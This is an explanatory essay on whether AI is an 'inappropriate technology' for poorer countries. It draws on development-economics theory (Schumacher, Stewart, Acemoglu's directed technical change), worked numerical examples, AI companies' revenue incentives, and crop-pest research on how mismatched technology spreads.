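# AI built for rich countries: inappropriate technology, global adoption and influence over standards

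## What it means for a technology to suit one country and not another

Development economists call a technology inappropriate when it fits the conditions of its inventors' markets and is less productive, or less used, where conditions differ. In the 1970s they meant factory machinery that European and North American firms had designed for high wages and plentiful capital. Some economists now apply the term to artificial intelligence, because the companies that build the leading systems mostly work where wages are high, written records are plentiful, and electricity and internet connections rarely fail. Whether AI suits local conditions matters most to the countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income ("poorer countries" for short), most of which import their AI.

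Economists call the broad kinds of input used to make things factors of production: unskilled labour, skilled labour, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and land. A factor price is what a firm pays to use one of them, such as a wage for labour or a rental or interest cost for capital. Factor prices differ between countries largely because supplies differ. Where workers are plentiful and machines are scarce, wages are low and machines are expensive to use. The technology frontier is the most productive techniques in use anywhere, and economists often measure a country's backwardness by its distance from that frontier.

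### One product, two methods

Stewart (1978) chose cement blocks for a case study, *Cement Block Manufacture in Kenya*, because Kenyan producers were known to make them in several ways. The figures below are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any choice between such methods. A machine-heavy method makes 1,000 blocks with 2 hours of labour and $60 of machine time. A labour-heavy method makes the same number with 20 hours of labour and $6 of tools. Materials cost the same either way, so the table omits them.

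| Cost of 1,000 blocks | Machine-heavy method | Labour-heavy method |
|---|---|---|
| At a wage of $20 an hour | $100 | $406 |
| At a wage of $1 an hour | $62 | $26 |

Which method is better depends on local prices. At a wage of $3 an hour both cost $66, and the machine is cheaper only when the wage is higher. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2020) points out that capital is also more expensive relative to labour in countries such as India and Brazil. If machine time and tools both cost twice as much, the wage above which the machine is cheaper rises from $3 to $6.

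Now suppose that engineers in the high-wage country cut the cost of machine time from $60 to $20. At the high wage, 1,000 blocks now cost $60, a saving of $40. At the low wage they cost $22, just under the $26 of the labour-heavy method. The machine will now spread to the low-wage country, but it saves only $4 there and cuts paid work from 20 hours to 2. A technology can thus be inappropriate in two ways. People may not adopt it, or they may adopt it and gain little.

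The United Nations University's *Technology and employment*, a review of industrial case studies, concludes that the prices of labour and capital affect the choice of technology less than many other influences do. In sugar processing, the price of the raw material may matter more. Labour-intensive methods also need supervisors, whose pay can cancel out the saving from low wages.

### From Schumacher to Stewart

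E. F. Schumacher popularised the idea. He began promoting "intermediate technology" abroad during his twenty years as an economist at Britain's National Coal Board (Leonard 2022, *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’*). In *Small is Beautiful* (1973), he argued that modern industry had grown up in societies with much capital and little labour, and so could not suit societies with little capital and much labour. He graded technologies by the cost of equipment per workplace, symbolically calling a poor country's traditional methods a $1 technology and a rich country's methods a $1,000 technology. He wanted a $100 technology in between, much more productive than the traditional methods but simple enough for local people to repair on the spot.

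Schumacher based his case on how long a worker would have to save to buy a workplace. If a workplace costs about one year's earnings, as he reckoned it did in rich countries, a worker who saves a month's pay each year can buy one in twelve years. If it costs ten years' earnings, saving at the same rate takes 120 years. The expensive technology therefore cannot spread through ordinary growth, and he thought it did harm on arrival because it destroyed traditional jobs faster than it created modern ones.

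Schumacher thought it more important for everybody to produce something than for a few people to produce a great deal, and he expected output to follow once people had work. Some later evidence fits poorly with that expectation. *Should “Appropriate Technology” Be Revived?* (Verhoogen, 2022) cites Gustavo de Souza's research on a Brazilian programme that taxed leases of foreign technology and subsidised innovation at home. The firms most exposed to the programme patented more and shifted their spending towards workers who had not finished high school, as advocates of appropriate technology would want. But their workforces also ended up roughly 16% smaller, relative to those of less exposed firms. A tax on foreign licences is very different from a $100 workshop, but the result suggests that labour-heavy techniques can reduce employment if they make firms less productive.

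Schumacher also believed that enough intermediate techniques already existed, though scattered and little known, to give everybody work. Frances Stewart, a development economist at Oxford, gave reasons to doubt this. Standard growth theory assumed a range of efficient techniques, so that a firm facing low wages could always pick one with more workers and fewer machines. The economist Richard Eckaus had answered that there was generally one efficient technique for each industrial product. In *AT then and now*, a talk looking back on that debate, Stewart (2022) explains why history supports Eckaus's view. As knowledge advances, new techniques come to produce more from both labour and capital, and the older ones then cost more to use at any wage. Manufacturers stop making the old machines, and when products go out of date, so do the techniques for making them. In the 1970s rich countries did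 96% of the world's research and development, so almost everything new suited their factor prices. Stewart concluded that poorer countries could not simply select appropriate technology from what already existed, and that somebody had to develop it.

The case studies of the 1970s and 1980s complicate this because, according to the United Nations University review, they found a wide choice of techniques. The choice was widest for crude products and simple consumer goods, and narrower where buyers wanted precision. *Maize Grinding in Kenya* (1978), from Stewart's own fieldwork, lists the wooden pestle and mortar, hand-operated mills, water mills, hammer mills and modern roller mills. But large roller mills make refined flour, while hammer mills make a coarser, cheaper kind, so someone who insists on refined flour has few techniques to choose from.

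The most lasting part of Stewart's work is the idea, set out in *The Choice of Technique* (1978), that every technique is a bundle of characteristics reflecting the economy for which it was first developed. A buyer who wants a technique for its labour requirement must also accept its other characteristics. Verhoogen doubts the appropriate-technology movement's remedies, but agrees that a sector typically offers a few techniques with nearly fixed proportions of labour and capital, and that better products usually require the newer, more capital-intensive ones. There are exceptions, such as hand-made luxury goods, which sell to the rich but take a great deal of labour to make.

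Stewart (1987), in *Macro-Policies for Appropriate Technology in Developing Countries*, contrasts two definitions of "appropriate" technology. Under the first, the appropriate technique is whichever maximises social welfare with the available resources, which might be a vast automated plant. The second defines it by a list of traits, including more labour, less capital, less skill, local materials and small scale, and can lead people to choose a technique that is simply worse. Economists now use "inappropriate technology" in a narrower sense, which concerns how far a technology's usefulness falls as conditions depart from those of its inventors. The term does not imply a preference for small or simple technologies.

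### Four kinds of mismatch

The mismatch in the block example is capital intensity, since the technique uses expensive capital to save cheap labour. With AI the mismatch takes a different form, because users can rent time on somebody else's computers. But AI still saves hours of work, and an hour of work is worth less where wages are low.

A skill mismatch arises when a technique needs workers who are plentiful in the inventor's country but scarce in the user's. Economists used to divide workers into those with and without a college education. Acemoglu (2022), in *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology*, argues that new technology now favours people with postgraduate training over everyone else, and that poorer countries lag further behind in postgraduate skills. An AI system that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check is poorly suited to countries where lawyers are scarce. A system that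 didn't need the lawyer would suit those countries better.

The effect of environment is clearest in farming, where a seed bred to resist one insect is no help against another. Data has a similar effect in AI. A diagnostic system trained on one country's hospital records reflects that country's diseases, scanners and note-taking habits, and it can make more errors when any of these change. This mismatch does not depend on factor prices, so cheaper computing would not fix it.

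The last kind of mismatch, in product and scale, comes from Stewart's bundles. A technique may come tied to a product that poor buyers do not want or cannot afford, or to a volume of output that a small firm cannot reach. An AI assistant built into office software suits a company whose staff work at computers. A farmer with two hectares and a basic phone might get more from a spoken answer to one question about a sick plant, which is a different product even if it uses the same model.

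### The same symptom from other causes

Mismatch is only one reason a firm might not use a frontier technique. In the low-wage country, making 1,000 blocks costs $62 with the original machine and $26 by hand, so even a well-run firm with easy credit would turn the machine down because of mismatch. The improved machine suits the country, because it lowers the cost to $22. But if the firm's staff can get only half the normal output from it, the cost rises to $44 and the firm goes back to hand work. This firm lacks absorptive capacity, the ability to find, adopt and use techniques invented elsewhere. If the staff are competent but an import duty adds half to the cost of machine time, the blocks cost $32, and the obstacle is a barrier to adoption. A count of machines would be the same in all three cases, but the first calls for a different machine, the second for better training and the third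 for a lower tariff.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, put these obstacles into a single model. For each unit of effort that a firm spends on upgrading, improvements arrive at the rate

B = θ · b(q, ι)

Here θ is absorptive capacity, which in this model also includes some barriers to adoption. The ratio q is the country's technology level divided by that of the frontier, and ι measures how badly frontier technology fits the country. The function b falls as ι rises. It also falls as q rises, because a country close to the frontier has less left to copy. Separate terms cover the cost of adoption, the risk that officials or others seize a firm's profits, and the extra interest that firms pay where credit markets work badly. In the long run, every country in the model grows as fast as the frontier but stays its own fixed distance behind. A worse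 fit increases that distance, which lowers the country's relative income without permanently lowering its growth rate.

Because θ multiplies b, halving absorptive capacity has the same effect on B as a mismatch that halves b. Low use of AI in a country is therefore weak evidence that AI does not suit it. Better evidence would be that a technology performs worse the more a place's conditions differ from its inventors', among users who are equally able and free to adopt it. Some cases will remain ambiguous. If a tool fails whenever the power goes out, for example, it may be reasonable to blame either the tool's design or the grid.

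### How AI reaches users, and the argument about it

A company pays a large fixed cost to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. After that, each answer costs little more than the computing power needed to produce it. Some people pay for a subscription to a chat assistant, while businesses that build the model into their own software usually pay according to how much text goes in and comes out. Other developers publish the model's learned parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run and modify this open-weight model.

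A country can use AI without building any. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a country whose firms reach a foreign model through a web interface. AI's effectiveness there rises over time by a fraction of its remaining gap with the global frontier. That fraction depends on factors such as trade, foreign investment and absorptive capacity. Poorly matched industries or skills only slow the catch-up, so if the frontier stood still, the country would eventually get everything AI offers anyone else, and its only loss would be the delay. People who call AI inappropriate think such countries lose more than time.

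Acemoglu made that case in 2020, calling AI a classic example of inappropriate technology, and two years later warned that it could become the "mother of all inappropriate technologies". In 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues put the argument conditionally, saying that AI may widen the gaps between nations to the extent that developers optimise it for advanced economies and aim to save on the factors of production that are scarce there. The argument has five premises.

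1. Inventors design for their own markets. Acemoglu observes that a few American and Chinese companies set the direction of AI, and argues that advanced economies have no reason to invest in technologies that use more labour. The inventors' markets are more varied than they were in the 1970s, however. Stewart put China's research and development at 84% of the American level in 2022, and India's above Britain's.

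2. AI carries those conditions with it. The finished system has to depend on the wages, data and infrastructure of the place that produced it. Not every invention does: a pocket calculator works as well in Lagos as in London.

3. Where conditions differ, people use AI less and get less from it. The opposing view is that poorer countries are short of expertise, and that a technology which supplies expertise cheaply could be worth more to them than to anyone. Acemoglu grants part of this, and names teaching, health care and advice to farmers as promising uses.

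4. Later adaptation closes only part of the gap. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) holds that developing countries need not build giant all-purpose models, but that importing AI tools is not enough and countries must adapt them to local languages and institutions. If such adaptation proves cheap and thorough, this premise is false.

5. The countries that AI is designed for gain income, and influence over the norms that govern it. The claim about income weakens if AI turns out to work equally well everywhere. The claim about influence might survive even then, since the companies that build the leading systems, and the governments that regulate those companies, would still decide a good deal about how AI behaves in other countries.

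## Why inventors design for rich-country conditions

In "A New View of Technological Change" (1969), the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz challenged growth theory's standard assumption that an advance raises output by much the same proportion at every combination of capital and labour. They thought it more plausible that an advance improves only the technique in use, and perhaps a few similar ones. Under the standard assumption, a discovery on an American farm would help a Kenyan farm just as much, and no technology could be inappropriate anywhere.

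### Improving what is already in use

Their main explanation was learning by doing. People find ways to improve a technique by using it every day, so techniques that nobody uses don't improve. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, gives the example of farming. Rich countries keep improving tractors, mechanical harvesters and satellite guidance, but those improvements may be worth little where farmers own no such machines. He adds that some firms in poorer countries may then choose the heavily improved, capital-intensive techniques even though capital is expensive there. That would leave less capital for everyone else and could split the economy into a few modern firms and many backward ones.

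Basu and Weil (1998), in *Appropriate Technology and Growth*, build a growth model on the same idea. They assume that knowledge crosses borders instantly and that adopting a technique costs nothing. Improvements still spread slowly, because each one works only with a particular combination of inputs. A country that farms with hoes gains nothing from a better tractor until it has saved enough to buy tractors. Lahiri, Ding and Chinzara (2017), in *Technology Adoption, Adaptation and Growth*, describe this principle as a threshold, with countries adopting more capital-intensive technologies only once they have accumulated enough capital.

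In this model, countries with the same policies eventually reach the same income, even if some start out much poorer. Mismatch therefore delays a poorer country's catching up but does not prevent it.

Acemoglu objects that both accounts treat technological progress mostly as a by-product of production. Rich countries lead in technology because companies there spend heavily on research, so a theory of inappropriate technology has to explain how those companies choose what to work on.

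### Free copying and a lasting gap

*Productivity Differences* (Acemoglu and Zilibotti, 2001) offers a theory in which technology is mismatched to poor countries' skills rather than their capital. In its model, all research takes place in a rich North, and firms in a poorer South copy every Northern invention at almost no cost. Firms can make each good with either unskilled workers and one set of machines or skilled workers and another set. Skilled workers are more plentiful in the North, so inventors there develop more machines for them. Southern firms have the same machines but too few skilled workers, so they have to use unskilled workers for many jobs that skilled workers do in the North. Inventors have done little to make unskilled workers productive in those jobs.

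In the early 1960s, for example, the American manufacturer Cummins set up production of the same diesel truck engine with Komatsu in Japan and Kirloskar in India. The Japanese plant soon matched American quality and cost. The Indian plant's quality was low and its costs were 3.5 to 4.1 times the American level, apparently because workers lacked the skill to convert techniques and draw up new specifications. The example is ambiguous, because a firm whose staff can't convert techniques also lacks absorptive capacity.

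Acemoglu and Zilibotti's comparison of 27 manufacturing industries in 22 countries better distinguishes between the two explanations. Their model implies that poorer countries lag less in skill-intensive industries, even though these tend to use the newest technology. Where skilled workers are scarce, the goods they make sell at high prices, which raises those industries' measured productivity. In the poorer countries, productivity averaged 22% of the American level in the nine least skill-intensive industries and 30% in the nine most skill-intensive. Rich countries showed no such pattern. However, neither did India, Indonesia or Ecuador, and the result usually loses statistical significance when industries are weighted by employment, unless India is left out.

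Acemoglu and Zilibotti also estimated how much of the world's income gap the mismatch could explain. If countries differed only in schooling and capital, workers in poorer countries would produce on average 41% as much as American workers. Including the mismatch lowers the estimate to 28%, much closer to the actual figure of about 20%. They regard this as an upper bound on the effect, because the calculation ignores every other cause of low productivity.

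### What makes an invention profitable

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when a factor of production becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. That seems to conflict with a model in which inventors serve the workers who are plentiful. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) put both forces into one framework and gave its name to the theory that profit decides which factors, tasks and markets new inventions serve.

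Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a lecture for MIT students, gives a simple version. An inventor can develop a new kind of machine for skilled workers or for unskilled workers. Let v be the profit from the first divided by the profit from the second. Three other ratios, also skilled over unskilled, determine it: the price of the goods that each group makes (p), the number of workers in each group (h), and the number of kinds of machine that already exist for each (n). Firms buy more machines when the goods sell for more and when they employ more people to use the machines, so

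v = p^(1/β) · h

where β is the weight of labour in production. The first term is the price effect. It encourages invention for scarce workers, because the goods they make are expensive. The second is the market-size effect, which encourages invention for plentiful workers, because more of them will use the machine.

The two effects are connected, since a larger supply of skilled workers, or of machines for them, lowers the price of what they make. Leaving out constants for consumers' tastes,

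p^(1/β) = (n · h)^(−1/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one group of workers can replace the other. If skilled wages rise by 1% relative to unskilled wages and firms respond by cutting the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers by 2%, σ is 2. The higher it is, the less prices fall when skilled workers become more plentiful. Putting the second equation into the first gives

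v = n^(−1/σ) · h^((σ−1)/σ)

Inventors keep working on whichever kind of machine is more profitable until the two are equally so. If both cost the same to invent, that happens when v = 1, and then

n = h^(σ−1)

When σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger, and a country with many skilled workers develops more machines for them. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out. Below 1, the price effect is stronger, and inventors develop more machines for the scarce group. Most estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2, according to Acemoglu.

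### A worked example

In the data that Acemoglu and Zilibotti used, about 70% of American workers had a high-school education, compared with 15% in the poorer countries. Suppose a rich country and a poorer one have these proportions of skilled workers, meaning those with a high-school education, and inventors can afford to develop 100 kinds of machine. To isolate the mismatch, suppose also that capital costs the same in both countries and that skilled and unskilled workers are equally productive without machines.

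If σ is 2, then n equals h. Inventors who serve the rich country develop 70 kinds of machine for skilled workers and 30 for unskilled workers. With 100 workers in each country, output is proportional to

(√(unskilled workers × their kinds of machine) + √(skilled workers × their kinds of machine))²

The rich country's output is (√(30 × 30) + √(70 × 70))², or 10,000. The poorer country copies all 100 machines for free, and its output is (√(85 × 30) + √(15 × 70))², or about 6,870. That is 31% less, with the same machines and equally able people. If inventors had developed 85 kinds of machine for unskilled workers and 15 for skilled workers, the poorer country would also have produced 10,000.

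The loss depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Kinds for skilled workers if inventors serve the rich country | Kinds for skilled workers if inventors serve the poorer country | Output the poorer country loses by using the rich country's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 70 | 28% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | none |
| 1.4 | 58 | 33 | 9% |
| 2 | 70 | 15 | 31% |

Across the range of most estimates, the loss runs from 9% to 31%. When σ is 0.5, the rich country's inventors concentrate on machines for unskilled workers, but these don't suit the poorer country. Neither group can easily do the other's work, so the poorer country is held back by its shortage of skilled workers and needs machines that make the most of them. Similarly, a faster trolley is little help to a hospital that already has more porters than its one surgeon can keep busy. Acemoglu shows that in this model, invention shifts relative demand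 towards the factor that is plentiful in the inventors' market, whatever the value of σ.

History gives the theory some support. Rich-country technology has not always favoured educated workers. In the nineteenth century, when the number of unskilled workers was growing fast, manufacturers of firearms, clocks and sewing machines used interchangeable parts to replace skilled artisans.

The economist Walker Hanlon's research on British cotton, which Acemoglu summarises in the lecture, provides a more direct test. The American Civil War cut off much of Britain's American cotton, and Indian cotton, which is harder to prepare for spinning, became relatively plentiful. Inventors responded with a burst of patents for spinning machinery, apparently aimed at Indian cotton. The relative price of Indian cotton then rose, even though it was more plentiful than before. Indian cotton had always been difficult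 to spin, but the burst of patents came when British mills needed the fibre.

### Why poorer countries have so little pull

In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model, inventors design machines only for Northern workers because they earn nothing in the South. Southern governments do not enforce foreign patents, so a local firm copies each machine and keeps the profit. If inventors could collect payment in the South, they would develop more machines for unskilled workers.

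In the worked example, if the two countries have equally large workforces, σ is 2, and inventors can sell in both, inventors would develop about 41 kinds of machine for skilled workers instead of 70. The poorer country's loss would fall from 31% to about 9%, but the rich country would also lose about 9% because its machines would no longer fit it perfectly. The poorer country would also have to pay foreign inventors. In practice the shift would be smaller, because poorer countries spend less per worker on machines.

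Trade gives Northern inventors a stronger reason to develop machines for skilled workers. When countries trade, prices in the North also reflect the South's shortage of skilled workers, so skill-intensive goods become more valuable there. Acemoglu and Zilibotti find that trade narrows the productivity gap between North and South but widens the gap in output per worker.

They also assume that the South does no research of its own, which is too strong. *Direction of Innovation in Developing Countries and Its Driving Forces* (Fu and Shi, 2022) describes much invention that patent counts miss. About half of the firms in a Ghanaian survey had introduced a new or significantly improved product between 2012 and 2014. But only 1.8% had made one that was new to the world, and most of the rest were adapting things that already existed elsewhere. Local firms in low-income countries thus often adapt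 foreign technology but have little influence over its direction. China fits neither the model's North nor its South, because it does research on nearly America's scale but has much lower wages.

### Where AI companies earn their money

The theory implies that AI developers will improve whatever their paying customers want. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion in 2025 and about $50 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by the market-research firm Sacra. Sacra attributes more than half of the revenue to business customers.

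The company's plans follow that money. Digital Watch's *Strong growth pushes OpenAI past $20 billion in annualised revenue* reports that for 2026 it chose to emphasise health, science and business uses, and to develop software agents that carry out office work continuously across several tools. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*, Sarah Friar, the finance chief, also named drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling as future sources of income. Most of these are jobs for highly paid specialists, though poorer countries need medical expertise at least as badly as rich ones.

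Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to measure progress, can influence research too. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, tests AI on work from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to America's GDP. That is a sensible test of whether AI can do valuable work in America, but a similar one for Ghana would include far more farming and informal trade.

It is harder to say which countries the revenue comes from. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* puts the United States and India among the leaders in total users, and small rich countries such as Singapore and the Netherlands ahead in the share of people who use ChatGPT. It also reports that, among more than 70 countries with many users, the leading countries use three times as much of the model's reasoning per person as the lagging ones, a sign that their requests are more demanding. These figures measure use,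 and a large number of users need not bring in much revenue, since one customer on OpenAI's $200-a-month plan pays as much as 25 on its $8 plan.

Poorer countries do have some influence on AI companies. OpenAI offered its $8 plan in 171 countries before bringing it to the United States in January 2026, so it evidently wanted customers who would not pay $20. The reporter Sri Muppidi writes in *OpenAI’s International Conundrum* that the company hopes to have nearly a third of the world's people using ChatGPT by the start of the next decade. It cannot reach that goal without users in poorer countries, because only about a sixth of the world's people live in high-income ones. But a lower price does not show that a company has designed its product differently. Research spending on problems that matter mainly to the new customers would be better evidence.

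Acemoglu and Zilibotti argue that inventors have no incentive to design for the South because firms there can copy inventions without paying. This explanation fits poorly with AI models that run only on the developer's computers. A company in Lagos can't copy a model that OpenAI keeps on its own machines, and has to pay for access however weak local patent enforcement is. For these models, low spending in the South better explains the missing incentive. Open-weight models fit the theory better, because anyone can run them without paying the developer.

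### Acemoglu's warning about AI

In a 2020 Project Syndicate article mainly about automation, Acemoglu wrote that the large technology companies were directing research towards automating tasks that involve prediction, language, and recognising patterns and images. Most poorer countries still compete in world markets through plentiful, fairly cheap labour, so he argued that automating routine physical and mental work was "the last thing the developing world needs".

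This argument differs from the one about skilled workers, but directed technical change can accommodate it if capital and labour replace skilled and unskilled workers in the formula. Acemoglu's lecture puts σ for these two factors below 1, so the price effect is the stronger one. Inventors in a country with plentiful capital therefore concentrate on getting more out of scarce labour, which raises the demand for capital relative to labour. A simpler reason, from the cement-block example, is that saving an hour of work is worth more where wages are high.

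In 2022 Acemoglu gave two reasons to expect AI to suit poorer countries less well than earlier technologies had. First, companies now collect detailed data on their customers and constantly test small variations of a product on them, so they can tailor inventions more closely to their own market. Second, automation had already been hurting less-educated workers. He and the economist Pascual Restrepo attribute 50–70% of the change in America's wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to automation. Acemoglu blames this partly on American conditions, such as lighter taxes on capital than on labour and the weakening of workers' bargaining power. Other countries import technology shaped by those conditions. He based his "mother of all inappropriate technologies" warning on this combination of fine targeting and automation.

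He gave that warning in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI he had in mind did narrow jobs, such as sorting images or predicting what customers would click, and a company had to build or train a separate system for each one. His argument about fine targeting applies better to those systems than to a chat assistant that will discuss a tax return, a rash or sick livestock.

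### General capability and scarce chips

Developers of frontier models can reply that they want a model that is good at everything, not one that saves a particular factor of production, and that they train it on text about nearly every subject. If training that improves a model's programming also improves its advice on crop disease, nobody needs to invent separately for farmers. This reply implies that AI fits the old theory Atkinson and Stiglitz attacked, in which an advance made for one kind of user raises productivity for all kinds.

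The reply works only if one product serves everyone about equally well. It is not enough for discoveries in one area to help researchers in another. Acemoglu's lecture includes a case in which existing knowledge about both kinds of machine contributes equally to research on either, but the formula for n is the same and inventors still choose the more profitable kind.

Frontier models satisfy that assumption in part. The same model answers a banker in New York and a teacher in Nairobi, without a separate invention for each. But developers also decide which tasks to train a model on after its initial training, which failures to spend money fixing, and which products to build around it. They can make those decisions according to profit, even when the underlying technology is general. For example, a company can assign a thousand engineers to an office assistant and none to a telephone service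 for farmers.

Early choices are also hard to reverse when research builds on itself. Acemoglu's lecture describes technologies in which each advance makes the next one of the same kind cheaper to develop. If two such technologies are also close substitutes, the one that starts far enough ahead attracts all the research, as fossil fuels did for a long time over renewable energy. AI for office work has a large head start over AI for small farms. That would matter less if advances in office AI carried over to farm AI, as developers assume in their reply.

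A different counterargument starts from Hicks's idea that inventors try to economize on whatever is expensive. Computing power is expensive everywhere, and for some developers it is especially scarce. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, which gives Chinese companies a strong reason to do more with fewer or weaker chips. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text it produces, which greatly reduces the computing needed for an answer. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, as several other Chinese developers do with theirs.

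DeepSeek's engineers had trouble getting equipment that rich-country firms took for granted, so they faced something like a poorer country's problem, even though they were not designing for Ghana. A technique that saves computing is useful wherever computing is expensive relative to incomes. American companies want such savings too, because computing costs reduce their profit on every answer. This weakens the claim that inventors in rich markets will always neglect what poorer users need. But scarce chips give developers no similar reason to learn a language that few of their customers speak, or to test a medical assistant in a clinic without a laboratory.

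## What crop research shows about mismatched technology

Low use of a technology in poorer countries is weak evidence of mismatch, because it can have other causes. A good test of the theory needs a mismatch that researchers can measure precisely and that poverty did not cause. The economists Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry found such a mismatch in the insects, fungi, bacteria and viruses that attack crops ("pests" for short).

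Moscona and Sastry (2025) conclude in *Inappropriate Technology* that mismatch explains 15–20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. The individual effect sizes below come from an earlier draft with the same title (Moscona and Sastry, 2022), which describes the steps behind that estimate.

### Pests as a measure of mismatch

Americans call the corn rootworm the "billion-dollar bug" because of the damage it does to maize. Seed companies have engineered maize that is toxic to the rootworm but harmless to other animals. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, the bigger threat is the maize stalk borer, which destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's maize each year. Engineered maize controls this pest less well. In *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, a 2021 Harvard article, Moscona counts five biotechnology patents on the stalk borer, compared with 5,334 on the rootworm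 and the European maize borer, the two main maize pests of the United States and western Europe.

Other crops show the same pattern. In a chart that Verhoogen reproduces from a 2021 draft of the study, pests found only in the United States were the subject of an average of 42.1 patents each, compared with 1.9 for pests found only in India and 1.0 for those found only in Brazil. American pests may do more damage, and Indian and Brazilian researchers may patent less of what they invent, but neither seems likely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

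The theory of directed technical change attributes the research focus on rich countries' pests to profit, since American farmers can pay more for seed. In Moscona and Sastry's model, researchers also favor local pests because they are easier to study. A breeder in Iowa, for example, has infested test fields nearby and colleagues who know the local insects.

To measure mismatch, they compare the pests that attack each crop in each pair of countries. Suppose ten pests attack maize in each of two countries, and the countries share four of them. In a simple version of the measure, the mismatch for maize is 60%. If the countries share nine of their ten wheat pests, the mismatch for wheat is 10%. The theory then predicts that the first country's wheat seeds will spread to the second more readily than its maize seeds.

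This design is strong because it compares crops within the same pair of countries. The distance between the countries, their trade relations and each country's poverty are the same for wheat and maize, so they can't explain why one kind of seed spreads between them and the other doesn't. Moscona and Sastry also allow for the first country being better at breeding wheat, or the second having more use for it. One weakness is that their pest records come from published research, which may cover pests in poorer countries less thoroughly.

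### Fewer seeds and smaller harvests

Moscona and Sastry used records of legal protection for new plant varieties, kept by an international body called UPOV, to track each variety from the country that first registered it to those that registered it later. For the median crop and pair of countries, pest differences reduced the transfer of varieties by 30%. Nearly all of this effect came from mismatch with the three countries that produced the most varieties of a given crop. Mismatch with other countries had no detectable effect, presumably because they had few new varieties to transfer.

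Many African countries don't offer legal protection for plant varieties, so they don't appear in the UPOV records. Moscona and Sastry partly filled this gap with data on the introduction of improved varieties in sub-Saharan Africa and with household surveys from eight African countries. In both sources, greater mismatch was associated with less use of improved seed.

When a crop's mismatch with the leading seed-breeding countries rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), output of that crop also fell, by 0.43 of a standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, that is roughly a drop from the 50th percentile to the 33rd.

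Poor soil or a bad climate for the crop does not seem to explain why places with unusual pests have lower harvests. When Moscona and Sastry adjusted for the yield that an agronomic model predicts from local geography, the effect stayed about the same size. They also repeated the analysis with each of the world's other countries in place of the leading seed breeders. If unusual pests were a sign of bad land, having different pests from Bolivia should predict poor harvests about as well as having different pests from the United States, but the estimates for countries that do little breeding cluster around zero. The effect also appears when they compare states within India and within Brazil, where national policy is the same for every state.

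### Two shifts in research

Another test uses changes in where research happens. A field's soil and pests change slowly, but their mismatch with conditions where the leading breeders work can change quickly if a large research centre opens somewhere with similar pests.

The first such change was the Green Revolution, an effort begun in the 1960s to breed high-yielding crops for the tropics. Large philanthropic foundations, worried about famine, paid for international research centres, including one for rice in the Philippines and one for wheat and maize in Mexico. Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2026) report in *Searching for Fish in Trees (緣木求魚)?* that world production of staple crops nearly tripled while farmland grew by only 30%. Moscona and Sastry find that farmers adopted more modern varieties and increased their output more where local pests resembled those around the new centres.

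The second was the rise of American biotechnology. Since 1990, a crop's output has grown more in places where its pests are similar to America's.

Neither change was a true experiment, because the foundations chose where to put their centres and much else happened in farming after 1990. But permanent differences in land quality would not easily explain either episode, since the places that gained were those that resembled whichever country was doing the new research.

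### How much of the gap it explains

These comparisons show that mismatch moves output from one crop or place to another. They can't show how productive farming would be without the mismatch, because farmers would switch crops and prices would change. Moscona and Sastry therefore built a model of world agriculture to simulate a world in which researchers knew as much about the neglected pests as about those of the leading countries.

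Their estimate of 15–20% comes from that kind of exercise. By that estimate, mismatch is an important cause of the productivity gap between countries, but other causes account for at least four-fifths of it. The 2022 draft put the figure at 15% and also estimated that mismatch lowers average agricultural productivity worldwide by 58%. Mismatch can lower the average that much and still have a modest effect on the gap if many countries in the middle of the range lose productivity too. The 58% also depends heavily on the imagined scenario, in which the whole gap in knowledge closes. The draft calls this scenario intentionally extreme, and no realistic research programme would achieve it.

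Moscona and Sastry also used the model to study what happens as Brazil, Russia, India and China do more of the world's agricultural research. On balance, the shift helps the least productive countries, because their pests are more like those of these four countries than those of the United States or western Europe. The shift could partly replace research that low-income countries would otherwise have to do themselves or get donors to fund. Moscona adds in his Harvard article that geopolitics may matter as much as ecology in deciding who gets the new seeds.

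Climate change might have a similar effect. As the world warms, pests are likely to spread towards the poles, and rich countries will have to deal with some that they now ignore. In the model, this could offset some of the harm that higher temperatures do to farming in poorer countries.

### Fitting the seed or changing the field

Moscona, Nunn and Robinson place the Green Revolution in a broader argument about development policy. They borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's 1967 distinction between "trait-taking" projects, which work with a society as it is, and "trait-making" projects, which succeed only if the society changes. In Hirschman's example, a national railway in Nigeria would have needed rival ethnic groups to share control of one large organisation, and corruption would have badly damaged it. Trucks needed only roads, because small firms in every region already owned and ran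 them.

On this view, the Green Revolution worked where breeders adapted crops to local conditions. When India imported high-yielding wheat from Mexico, the geneticist M. S. Swaminathan adapted it to Indian pests and diseases. He also bred it to have golden instead of red grain, to suit Indian breads.

Temple priests in Bali had long coordinated planting and irrigation across whole valleys. In the 1970s and 1980s officials, with guidance from the World Bank, pushed farmers to drop the priests' calendar and plant new rice varieties on faster, individual schedules. The officials didn't know that planting at the same time had controlled rice pests. Pests multiplied, crops failed, and recovery took decades.

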